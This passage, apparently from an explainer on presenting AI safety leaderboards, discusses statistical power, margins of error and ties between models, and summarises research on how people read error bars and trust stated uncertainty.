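The objection is stronger against small tests. If the publisher had used 100 prompts, A and C could have had 1 and 5 unsafe answers. The difference would still be 4 points, but the margin would be 4.7, so they would tie, which would benefit the developer of the weaker model. The linked report should state the smallest difference the test can reliably detect. With 1,200 prompts per model, the publisher has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 2.5%. If a test can't detect differences that matter to buyers, the publisher should enlarge it before announcing a tie.

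### Can the public use margins of error?

Many people, including scientists, misread error bars. In *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) asked researchers who had published in journals to move two averages on a chart until they were just significantly different. The 473 responses showed that many had serious misconceptions about how error bars relate to significance. Expecting a buyer to work out from two ranges whether A and B tie would be unrealistic, so the page uses tiers to show ties.

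There is fairly reassuring evidence that publishers can admit uncertainty without losing much trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure on a subject such as immigration or global warming, either alone or with its uncertainty given in numbers or words. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

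*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics. Among 10,519 people in several countries, giving a numerical range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but didn't affect trust in the source. Vague statements that a number was uncertain could lower trust in both, though this varied between countries. A ranking page should therefore print "1.0% (0.6–1.7%)" rather than "about 1%, subject to uncertainty".

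People can trust a number without using it well. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) tested decisions in *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error*. In three experiments, participants ran an imaginary road company and decided each night whether to pay for salt or risk a penalty for icy roads. They made better decisions when the temperature forecast included its uncertainty. Advice on whether to salt didn't help alone, but combining it with uncertainty produced the best decisions. By analogy, a ranking page with both tiers and ranges should work better than one with only tiers.

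The analogy is loose, because participants made many similar decisions about the weather, while a company might choose an AI model once a year. None of these experiments used a safety ranking. A publisher could test its page by showing half its visitors the ordinary leaderboard and half the full version, then asking both groups which model they would choose for a service that expects attackers. If half of one group and 60% of the other chose B, a test with about 385 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
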